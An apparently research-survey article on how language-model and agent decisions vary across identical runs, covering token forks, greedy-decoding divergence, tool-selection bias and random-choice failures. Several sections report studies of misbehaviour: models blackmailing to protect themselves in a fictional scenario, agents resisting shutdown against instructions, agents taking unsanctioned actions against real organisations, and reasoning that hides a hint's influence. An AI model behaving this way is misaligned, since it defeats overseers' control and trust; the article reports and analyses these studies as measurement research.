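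*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) formalises a similar process, in which a language model samples a first hypothesis and then writes reasoning that rarely contradicts it. The paper calls this an idealisation. Real reasoning has many branching points, and a model can change course at later ones.

### Greedy decoding in reasoning models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far greedy runs diverge once a token flips in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (also circulated as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with seven or eight billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Each model answered every problem under all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

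In one of their examples, the leading tokens under one configuration were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. Under another, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The logit gap between the two tokens was therefore about 0.125 in the first case and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could account for the change. The other candidates included "'m" and "'ve", so the preceding word was probably "I". The flip changed an ordinary phrase, and the two answers diverged from there.

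Besides the small gaps in reasoning models, Yuan and colleagues found that these models' results varied much more on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Model, in BF16 | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Standard deviation of answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 9,349 |
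| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 |

In FP32, both measures fell to zero or almost zero for all four models.

The 9.15-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same Qwen-based reasoning model was only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations. Individual results could still have reversed without changing the average much, as they did in the comparison of BF16 with FP16.

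The length figures are also hard to compare because Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which left the others far less room to vary. Longer texts also contain more positions where a flip can occur. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the extra spread comes from smaller gaps and how much from length.

The configuration still affected accuracy under sampling, but averaging over more runs reduced the effect. At a temperature of 0.7, with 16 runs per problem on AIME, the Qwen-based reasoning model's average accuracy varied between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.37 points. The standard deviation at 64 runs was higher in the more precise FP32, at 0.74 points, so most of the remaining variation probably came from sampling.

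Yuan and colleagues also proposed LayerCast, a remedy that stores the model's weights in BF16 but does all the arithmetic in FP32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

### Finding the forks

Comparing finished answers shows that runs diverged, but it doesn't show which token changed the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for that token by restarting a model from every position in its own answer. Their method has four steps:

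1. Record one answer from the model, along with the probabilities of the leading alternatives at each token.
2. At each position, substitute every alternative that has a probability of at least 5%, and let the model finish the answer 30 times.
3. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Weight the results by the token probabilities, to estimate how likely each final answer was at that position.

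The last step estimates the sum over reasoning paths that continue from each point in the text. A sudden change in the estimate marks a fork. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so the researchers used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered all of them.

In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on a particular date. At the start, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of a wrong name, and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. If the model wrote "Robin" at that position instead, the distribution of final answers was completely different. The model's confidence in its eventual answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so the final probabilities alone don't show the earlier uncertainty.

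Some forks were at tokens that seemed unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar cases from a small Llama model under greedy decoding. The most likely token was a comma, a full stop or "The", and the text that followed left out a quantity needed for the solution. When the researchers weakened the model's general bias towards common words, it produced a different token and reached the right answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such forks are.

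Using a statistical test, Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a letter-joining puzzle and 43% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions. The share was between 27% and 32% on two mathematics tasks and a trivia task, 7% for short stories, and zero for a coin-flipping puzzle. In six of the seven tasks, most answers had no detectable abrupt change, and the model usually favoured one outcome throughout.

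The answers look much less stable on a second measure, which estimates the chance that a model gets through a whole answer without sampling a token that would greatly shift the distribution of outcomes. With two possible answers, "greatly" means by at least 42 percentage points. The average chance was between 13% and 33% depending on the task, and 20% for the coin puzzle, where the first test had found no forks. The two results are compatible because the first test covers only the text the model wrote, while the second also counts alternatives it might have sampled. Many unlikely tokens can each carry a small chance of a different outcome, and those chances add up over a long answer. However, the second measure stops at the first large shift, so it ignores any later change that would reverse it.

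### Resampling a decision

Mathematics and trivia questions have right answers, so different lines of reasoning may still reach the same answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to decisions that depend more on judgement. In one fictional scenario, a model can threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to protect itself. The researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and restarted the model 100 times from each sentence.

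Removing a sentence once was not enough to measure its effect, because the models often wrote the same idea again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text, then compared the outcomes with those of the original. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival came first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A model can thus take the same action after a stated motive is removed from its reasoning. Because the experiment removed only written sentences, it doesn't rule out a preference that acts through the scores of other tokens.

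Another of their experiments suggests how that could happen. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 questions on which the hint worked although the model's reasoning never mentioned it. They copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The wrong answer became more common as they copied more sentences, usually gradually rather than with a jump at any one sentence. Across all the reasoning texts, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

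An agent can reach a decision at a fork, where a single token can determine the action, or by gradual drift, where many small choices favor the same action. Noise that changes one token can therefore reverse the action at a fork, but in gradual drift it leaves the other choices in place.

Macar and colleagues also studied a near-tie in a whole decision. They asked Qwen3-8B whether a job applicant should get an interview, using eight prompts chosen because its answers to them varied. It said yes in 46.3% of runs on average. They then generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of each résumé, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of a yes changed after each kind. A no was much more likely after sentences that described the candidate as overqualified. The near-even split therefore came partly from which considerations the model happened to write down. Those considerations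 were not entirely random, because they also varied with the candidate's name, which signalled gender and ethnicity.

### When the answer stops changing

A flip matters less once the reasoning has settled on an answer. For yes-or-no questions, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines that moment as the first point before the answer appears in the text when the log-odds favour the eventual answer by a large enough margin and do not later reverse.

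Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for a similar point by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and making it answer immediately. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In 3,119 texts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Google's Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In much of the text after that point, the models rechecked or questioned the answer without changing it.

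These results suggest that a flip late in the reasoning will usually change only the wording, while one before the jump can change the answer. But the researchers kept only texts in which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence, which makes a clear jump more likely. Forcing an answer also shows only the answer the model would give if it stopped there, and it might give a different one if it continued.

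They also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b to see which part mattered. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is uneven because changing only the later numbers left all the earlier reasoning intact. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a completed chain of reasoning tend to copy any answer stated in it, which may be why some answers stayed the same. In the same paper, stopping a model after each step of its own reasoning showed that the answer was not fixed early and that the steps contributed to it.

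### Forks in an agent's run

In an agent's run, a changed token can affect the outside world before the agent has finished reasoning. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) restarted agents from uncertain tokens and counted how many tokens they wrote before their first different action. The count was about two in WebShop (a simulated online shop), about 12 to 18 in ALFWorld (a text-based simulation of household tasks), and 30 in a task that required searching for answers. These figures don't measure how often a changed token leads to a different final result.

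Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested how much an agent's outcome can still change at the last step. In AgentClinic, an agent plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, can order tests and then gives a diagnosis. For each model, the researchers chose 20 cases that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and ran each case ten times. Then, for each run, they kept the consultation fixed and had the model produce only the final diagnosis ten more times.

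| Model | All ten diagnoses graded alike | Between 20% and 80% correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% of runs | 34% of runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

By the end of a consultation, it was almost always settled whether GPT-5.6-Terra would give the right diagnosis. Its runs on the same case still ended differently, so the variation came from the questions it asked, the tests it ordered and the replies it received. GPT-5-mini often gave the right diagnosis in some samples and a wrong one in others, even when given the same evidence.

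Ten samples are too few to show that an outcome was fixed. If each diagnosis had a 95% chance of being right, all ten would be right about 60% of the time. The grading also treats all wrong diagnoses as the same, so an agent that alternated between two wrong ones would look perfectly consistent.

An early step can shape the outcome even if it seems unimportant. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a step's direct effect on the final decision from its total effect, which includes the effect of later choices it changes. For example, a search that returns nothing useful could have almost no direct effect, but it might lead the agent to try a different tool that needs broader access.

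Measuring the total effect requires restarting the agent from the same situation, including the state of its files and tools. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) saved that state at 1,036 decision points and forced the agent to take each available type of action in a separate copy, which gave 3,115 outcomes. It ran each branch only once, at temperature zero. A single run cannot separate the effect of the forced action from the effect of a random difference later in the branch, so estimating how one choice changes the probability of an outcome would take many continuations from each copy.

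## How much agents' decisions vary between identical runs

Researchers measure how often an agent's decisions change by giving it the same task many times and comparing the results. Every run uses the same model, prompt, settings and starting files, but the sampler's random draws, rounding errors and tool responses may differ.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents repeatedly on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has solved the problem. The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming; and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the programs that run an agent's loop and supply its tools, and at two temperatures,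 the recommended one and zero. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, making 60,000 runs in total.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved from 21.4% to 26.4% of the tasks in one scaffold at a temperature of 0.6. Many published scores come from a single attempt at each task, so a reported improvement of two or three points could be luck.

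Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of scores between runs in any configuration. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero. This is good evidence that greedy decoding doesn't make scores repeatable, but only weak evidence that it makes them less steady, because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

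Greedy decoding (temperature zero) delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, two runs typically diverged at token 5 at a temperature of 1 and at token 56 at zero. At both temperatures, the first difference came within the first 1% of the run. In one pair at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a cascade from one small difference. That is plausible, but each run also included many later choices, so we can't tell from one pair whether the wording decided the outcome.

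### A steady average over unsteady tasks

In one scaffold at a temperature of 1, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. The difference, 37.4% or 187 tasks, is the share it solved in some attempts but not others, yet the ten overall scores stayed between 31.6% and 37.0%.

The overall score is steady because changes on different tasks mostly cancel. Suppose the agent always solves 72 of 500 tasks, solves 200 half the time and never solves the other 228. It then solves an average of 172 tasks, or 34.4%. The total varies by only about seven tasks from run to run, since some of the 200 uncertain tasks switch from failure to success while others do the opposite. But the results of any two runs would differ on about 100 tasks.

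These invented numbers come very close to the measured results, and so does a quite different set, in which the agent always solves 32 tasks, solves 140 in four runs out of five and solves another 140 in one run out of five:

| | Average score | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 1.5 points |
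| 200 tasks at 50% | 34.4% | 53.2% | 15.7% | 1.4 points |
| 140 tasks at 80%, 140 at 20% | 34.4% | 53.2% | 15.6% | 1.3 points |

In the first set, 200 tasks are evenly balanced, and in the second, none are. The number of decision-level near-ties therefore can't be determined from the overall figures without the counts for each task. Similarly, the permission agent's rate of requesting broad access could stay at 34% every day while the tasks on which it did so kept changing.

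The experiment's largest gain from retrying came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2 in one scaffold solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt and 60.3% at least once in five attempts. The model ran on Mistral's servers, so the researchers could not control which other requests the servers were processing.

### Where action sequences diverge

Two runs can both solve a task but take different actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compares the actions an agent takes across repeated runs. The agent had three tools, to search for documents, open one and submit an answer. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions, from HotpotQA, require combining facts from several documents.

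Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

Mehta also measured how often pairs of runs agreed at each step on 100 of the questions. Llama's runs agreed 38% of the time at step one, 27% at step two and 13% at step three, while Claude's still agreed 74% of the time at step two. The Llama figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because if its runs were still identical after two steps on half of the questions, average agreement at step two should be at least about 50%. The two measures probably define a matching action differently (one may count the wording of a search while the other ignores it), and how early a model diverges depends heavily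 on that definition.

Agreement at step two was little better than chance at predicting whether the most common final answer was correct. Agreement between the final answers predicted it better, but some wrong answers also recurred across runs. Claude took at most two different paths on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. Majority voting over three runs therefore improved accuracy by two points at most. Voting removes only random errors, and it would slightly strengthen a weak preference. If the permission agent requests broad access in 52.5% of runs, the majority of three runs will request it 53.7% of the time.

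The models ranked in the same order when Mehta measured how much their number of steps varied between runs on 50 programming tasks. The standard deviation was 18% of the average for Claude and 69% for Llama. *Beyond Reproducibility* found numerical variation of similar size across the models it tested, so noisier arithmetic in Llama is probably not the cause. The paper concludes that differences in models' benchmark performance more likely come from their probability distributions or the length of their answers. These two factors could also explain why some models act less consistently than others, though the paper did not test this.

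### Tool names and arguments

A tool call has a name, such as "send email", and arguments, such as the recipient and the text. Yagubyan (2026) measured the consistency of names and arguments separately in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input.

Tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical, based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of tools into another's. Arguments averaged 0.69, measured as the share of entries that matched exactly in calls at the same step. The argument score fell to 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

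Part of the gap comes from the scoring. If two runs call different tools at the same step, their arguments usually don't match either, so a different tool name lowers both scores. Arguments also include free text, such as the body of an email, where any change in wording counts as a mismatch.

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task, whereas variation in tool names did. Variation in search terms and date formats may be benign, but variation in some other arguments would not be. Suppose the permission agent has only one tool, "request access", with an argument that sets the scope to one repository or all of them. The tool names would match in every run even if the agent chose each scope half the time. Checking whether the agent had fixed the typo would not reveal the difference in scope either.

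In the same experiment, 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is weaker evidence that runs diverge early than it sounds, because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average.

### Choices made in the same situation

Comparing runs step by step can exaggerate how much an agent's choices vary. Suppose that in one run the permission agent finds the typo in a second repository too and requests broad access, while in another it never looks there and requests narrow access. The requests differ, but so does what the agent knew when it made them. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier measures. Once two runs diverge, the agent's later actions respond to different situations, so the noise in its choices can be measured only by comparing choices made in the same situation.

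GraphACM, their method, has three steps:

1. Describe each situation by the current state of the environment and relevant facts from the agent's history, such as which objects it has moved.
2. Merge matching situations from different runs, even if they occurred at different steps.
3. For each shared situation, calculate the share of pairs of runs that took the same action.

In one example, Qwen3.8-27B had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet in a text-based household simulation. Its first choice was a decision-level near-tie. Five of the ten runs began by looking around, and the other five went straight to a countertop. Agreement at this choice was 0.44, because only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of runs matched. The choice didn't affect the result, since all ten runs later reached a second countertop, acted identically from there on, and succeeded. Comparing the runs by step number would still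 have shown mismatches after they converged, because some runs were a step or more behind the others.

Agreement measures are almost blind to a weak preference. For a large number of runs, agreement equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the actions. With two options and a tilt of t away from even odds, this is

(1/2 + t)² + (1/2 − t)² = 1/2 + 2t².

The permission agent's tilt of 2.5 percentage points therefore raises agreement only from 50% to 50.125%. The score is also the same whichever option the agent favours, so a tester looking for a preference has to count how often the agent chose each option.

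Ma and colleagues also combine the scores from all situations into one score per task. Given one task the agent usually completed and one it usually failed, the combined score correctly distinguished them 81% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the best earlier consistency measure. But it counts a situation that only one run reached as complete disagreement, so it falls whenever runs separate, even if the agent never made two different choices in the same situation. The original objection therefore still applies to the combined score, though not to the scores for individual situations.

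How much an agent's decisions appear to vary depends on which situations the researchers treat as equivalent. A language model reads the whole transcript, so two situations that fit the same description can still give it different input. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which two runs are in the same state only if their entire histories match. Once two runs take different actions, their histories can never match again. To observe a later choice many times under this definition, researchers have to restart the agent repeatedly from a saved history.

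### Refusals

Repeated runs also show how stable a model's decision to refuse a harmful request is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each reply refused, complied or gave limited help. The judgement changed at least once across the 20 replies for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. The next table counts changes across the five seeds at a single temperature:

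| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Seeds have no effect under greedy decoding, so the changes at temperature zero must come from numerical perturbation or from the judge. The judge alone accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes. Llama's total over all 20 replies was 27% with one judge and 32% with another.

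These percentages also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives an unusual reply to some request 5% of the time, that reply has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. A larger share of changed decisions may only be the result of more runs.

The unstable decisions were concentrated where the rules are unclear. Llama gave the same judgement in fewer than 16 of 20 replies for 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. These categories are rough because Larsen assigned them by keyword search.

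### Shutdown and unauthorised actions

In some tests, researchers tell an agent that its computer is about to shut down while it still has work to finish, then count how often it interferes with the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports large differences between models. Some interfered in up to 97% of runs (95% confidence interval 96–98%) despite an explicit instruction not to. The interval covers only the uncertainty from repeating one set of conditions, and the rate changed with the instruction's wording and position in the prompt.

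BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* repeated a shutdown test on OpenAI's o4-mini, using public code from the research group Palisade and 100 runs per condition. The model resisted in about 15% of runs, with a standard error of about 3.6 points if the runs were independent. Sampling the final token at a temperature of 1 could produce this rate if the option to resist trailed by 1.7 logits in each run. An early difference between runs could also produce it, by leading 15% of the reasoning texts firmly towards resistance. The rate therefore does not show that the final choice was close in any run.

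The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The investigation found no resulting harm.

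These runs were not identical, because AISI used two versions of the test and errors in some prompts led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Some agents exceeded their limits even with correct instructions, so the errors don't explain every case. The runs were not independent either, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

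A model's rate of misbehaviour can also be higher than its predecessors' in one evaluation and lower in another. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tasks were different. A rate calculated across thousands of different tasks doesn't show how often the agent would change its decision if it repeated one of them.

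### Which noise is responsible

Abichandani and colleagues list several reasons why an agent's runs diverge, including random sampling, changes in what its tools return, and floating-point errors. Most experiments control only some of these:

| Experiment | Includes runs at temperature zero | Tool outputs fixed | Numerical noise controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Yes, half of all runs | No | No |
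| Mehta | Yes, on 20 questions | Yes | No |
| Yagubyan | No | Yes | No |
| Larsen | Yes, a quarter of all runs | No tools | No |

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) tested reasoning methods and tried to rule out possible causes of variation between runs one at a time. The variation persisted at temperature zero, so random sampling could not explain all of it. Changing the function that scored the answers reduced the variation, which suggests scoring adds noise, as the judge did in Larsen's experiment. The paper leaves batching, other server effects and mixture-of-experts routing for future work.

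Mehta's smaller test at temperature zero comes closest to isolating numerical noise in an agent, because the documents and search tool never changed. Each model answered 20 questions five times. Claude and Gemini took the same actions in all five runs of each question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different action sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3. At a temperature of 0.7, the averages were 1.7 for Claude, 2.2 for Gemini, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 3.3 for Llama. Sampling therefore seems to account for nearly all the variation in Claude and Gemini on these questions, but not in Llama.

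Numerical noise is a likely cause of Llama's remaining variation if the server applied the requested temperature, but Mehta found that this isn't safe to assume. At a requested temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first took identical actions in more than 99% of runs, and it began to vary only when Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. Without that change, Gemini would have appeared the most consistent of the four models.

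## Position, wording and other systematic cues

Repeating a run many times with the same prompt measures the effect of noise, but not the effect of the prompt itself. Some of that effect comes from details unrelated to the merits of the options, such as their order in a list. In experiments that vary these details, they often determine which of several equal options the agent chooses, so noise has little effect.

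### Five tools for the same job

*BiasBusters* gave agents a choice between interchangeable tools. The researchers took 50 tools from an online marketplace and arranged them in ten groups of five, such as five weather services. For each group they prepared 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. The agent received a request with a list of the five tools, wrote brief reasoning and called one. Each request was repeated five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once. The experiment covered seven models, at a temperature of 0.5 and with no top-p truncation.

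To measure how uneven the choices were, the researchers used total variation distance,

δ = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/K|,

where K is the number of options and pᵢ is option i's share of the choices. If one tool receives 60% of the calls and the other four receive 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. In other words, 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the shares even. With five tools, δ can't exceed 0.8, the value when one tool gets every call.

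The researchers calculated δ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two:

| Model | Tools | Positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
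| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

On the averaged measure, 25 to 38% of selections would have to change to make the shares even. An average of two distances doesn't strictly describe any single set of changes, but the figures for tools alone give nearly the same range, 25 to 37%. All the models except GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA also tended to favour the same tools, which independent noise in each model could not explain.

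### When no option is better

In most cases, either one tool received most of the calls and position had little effect, or the calls were split fairly evenly and position had a large effect.

Part of this contrast follows from rotating the list. A model that always picks the same tool will pick every position equally often, and a model that always picks whichever tool is listed first will pick each of the five tools 20% of the time. But rotation alone doesn't create a preference for certain positions when no tool dominates. If noise settled those choices, the model would pick every tool and every position about equally often.

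In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) found the same effect in a simpler setting. Six models played a game in which two players each pick one of two lettered options. One player wins the larger prize if the picks match, and the other wins it if they differ. In the symmetric version, neither option is better for either player. Foster varied the letters and the order of the options across 12 versions of each prompt.

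When the models played as the matching player and reasoned before answering, the three open models picked the first-listed option in 4,310 of 4,320 replies. The three hosted models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies each. Each option came first in half the prompts, so each was picked close to 50% of the time overall. Foster then made a match on one particular option pay four times as much. All six models picked that option in at least 95% of replies, and its place in the list mattered little.

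With reasoning off, the models answered with a single token, so the two-option formula applies directly. At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, Gemma 4 31B picked the first-listed option in all 480 replies of one set. This result would be unlikely unless that option typically led by at least about 5 logits, which is 50 times the gap in the permission example.

An option's letter, rather than its position, can be the decisive cue. Without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked the first-listed option almost exactly half the time overall, but it chose an option 48 percentage points more often when the option was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

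### Names and descriptions

Models can also break ties by choosing a familiar name. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. At a temperature of 0.7, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 expected if they had chosen uniformly at random.

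The same advantage disappeared when the products differed. When a real brand was compared with an invented one, Chu and Hou estimate that a rating about 0.075 stars higher was enough for the invented brand to win half the time. With the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand in 92% of comparisons, but Claude Sonnet chose it in only 22%. The brand name had a much larger effect than sampling noise, but a small difference in apparent quality could override it.

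Removing the informative cues doesn't necessarily leave the choice to noise. In one *BiasBusters* test, the researchers replaced the tools' descriptions and parameter details with random text. Gemini's choices became less even, with a δ of about 0.42 for the tools, compared with 0.365 in the main experiment. Some other cue must have influenced the choices, but it is hard to say which. The best predictor of which tools the models chose was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request, yet all seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation.

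Training can add a preference of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly described one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give.

### Temperature and top-p

The researchers also raised GPT-3.5's sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which reduced the average δ from about 0.350 to 0.285. The same tools remained popular, but their leads shrank a little.

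If small gaps between the tools had caused the bias, temperature should have had a much larger effect. For example, if one tool gets 60% of calls at a temperature of 0.5 and the other four get 10% each, raising the temperature to 2 would divide the gap by four and reduce the leader's share to 28%. δ would then fall from 0.40 to 0.08. The weaker effect in the experiment suggests that many of the preferences were large, or that the reasoning before the call had already settled the choice.

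The 0.006 effect of top-p mentioned earlier may not be real. Without truncation, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.340 in this test and 0.328 in the main experiment, so two measurements at what seem to be the same settings differed by twice that amount.

### Asking for a random choice

Models also choose unevenly when asked to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for several kinds of random pick, 200 times each. It answered 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and "heads" in 85% of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

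GPT-4o also failed to follow stated odds. When Jang and colleagues asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time. Such choices are not near-ties for the model, even when the options look evenly matched to a person. Across the tasks, the gap between the two leading tokens ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Turning a gap of 14 into 70/30 odds would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

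In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models to name a random integer from 1 to 30 and calculated the probabilities directly, which avoided sampling error. Ansari compared 15 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The tuned version's probabilities were less even in every pair. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, δ, the measure of unevenness, rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum for 30 options, and the tuned model gave 17 a probability of more than 99.9%. Top-p truncation at 0.95 typically increased δ by only 0.035.

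Ansari had to give the base and tuned versions different prompts, which could account for some of the difference. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and moved a model's weights in steps from their base values toward their tuned values. The closer the weights got to the tuned values, the further the model's answers moved from the requested odds. This makes tuning a likely cause, although the base models weren't reliable either.

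These habits differ enough between models to identify which model is answering. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports an identification score of 97% using two one-word answers to each of 25 selected questions, such as one about a bird or a dessert. The language of the request can also affect a model's choices. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-k2.5 spread its picks fairly evenly when asked in English for an integer between −10 and 10, but its choices collapsed completely when asked in Chinese.

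A model's claim that it chose at random is poor evidence of a tie. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that 65 to 98% of the answers two models had described as random followed a consistent preference, with the share depending on the model and dataset.

### Drawing outside the model

The remedy in *BiasBusters* is to make the random choice outside the model. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first lists the tools that can handle the request, and ordinary software then picks one at random, with each tool equally likely. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the average δ from 0.380 to 0.094.

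The software picks at random among the tools that pass the filter, without using the model's scores. If k tools pass, each has a probability of 1/k, whether their scores differ by 0.1 or 14. Raising the temperature only shrinks the difference between scores, so some of the model's preference remains at any temperature the developer can set.

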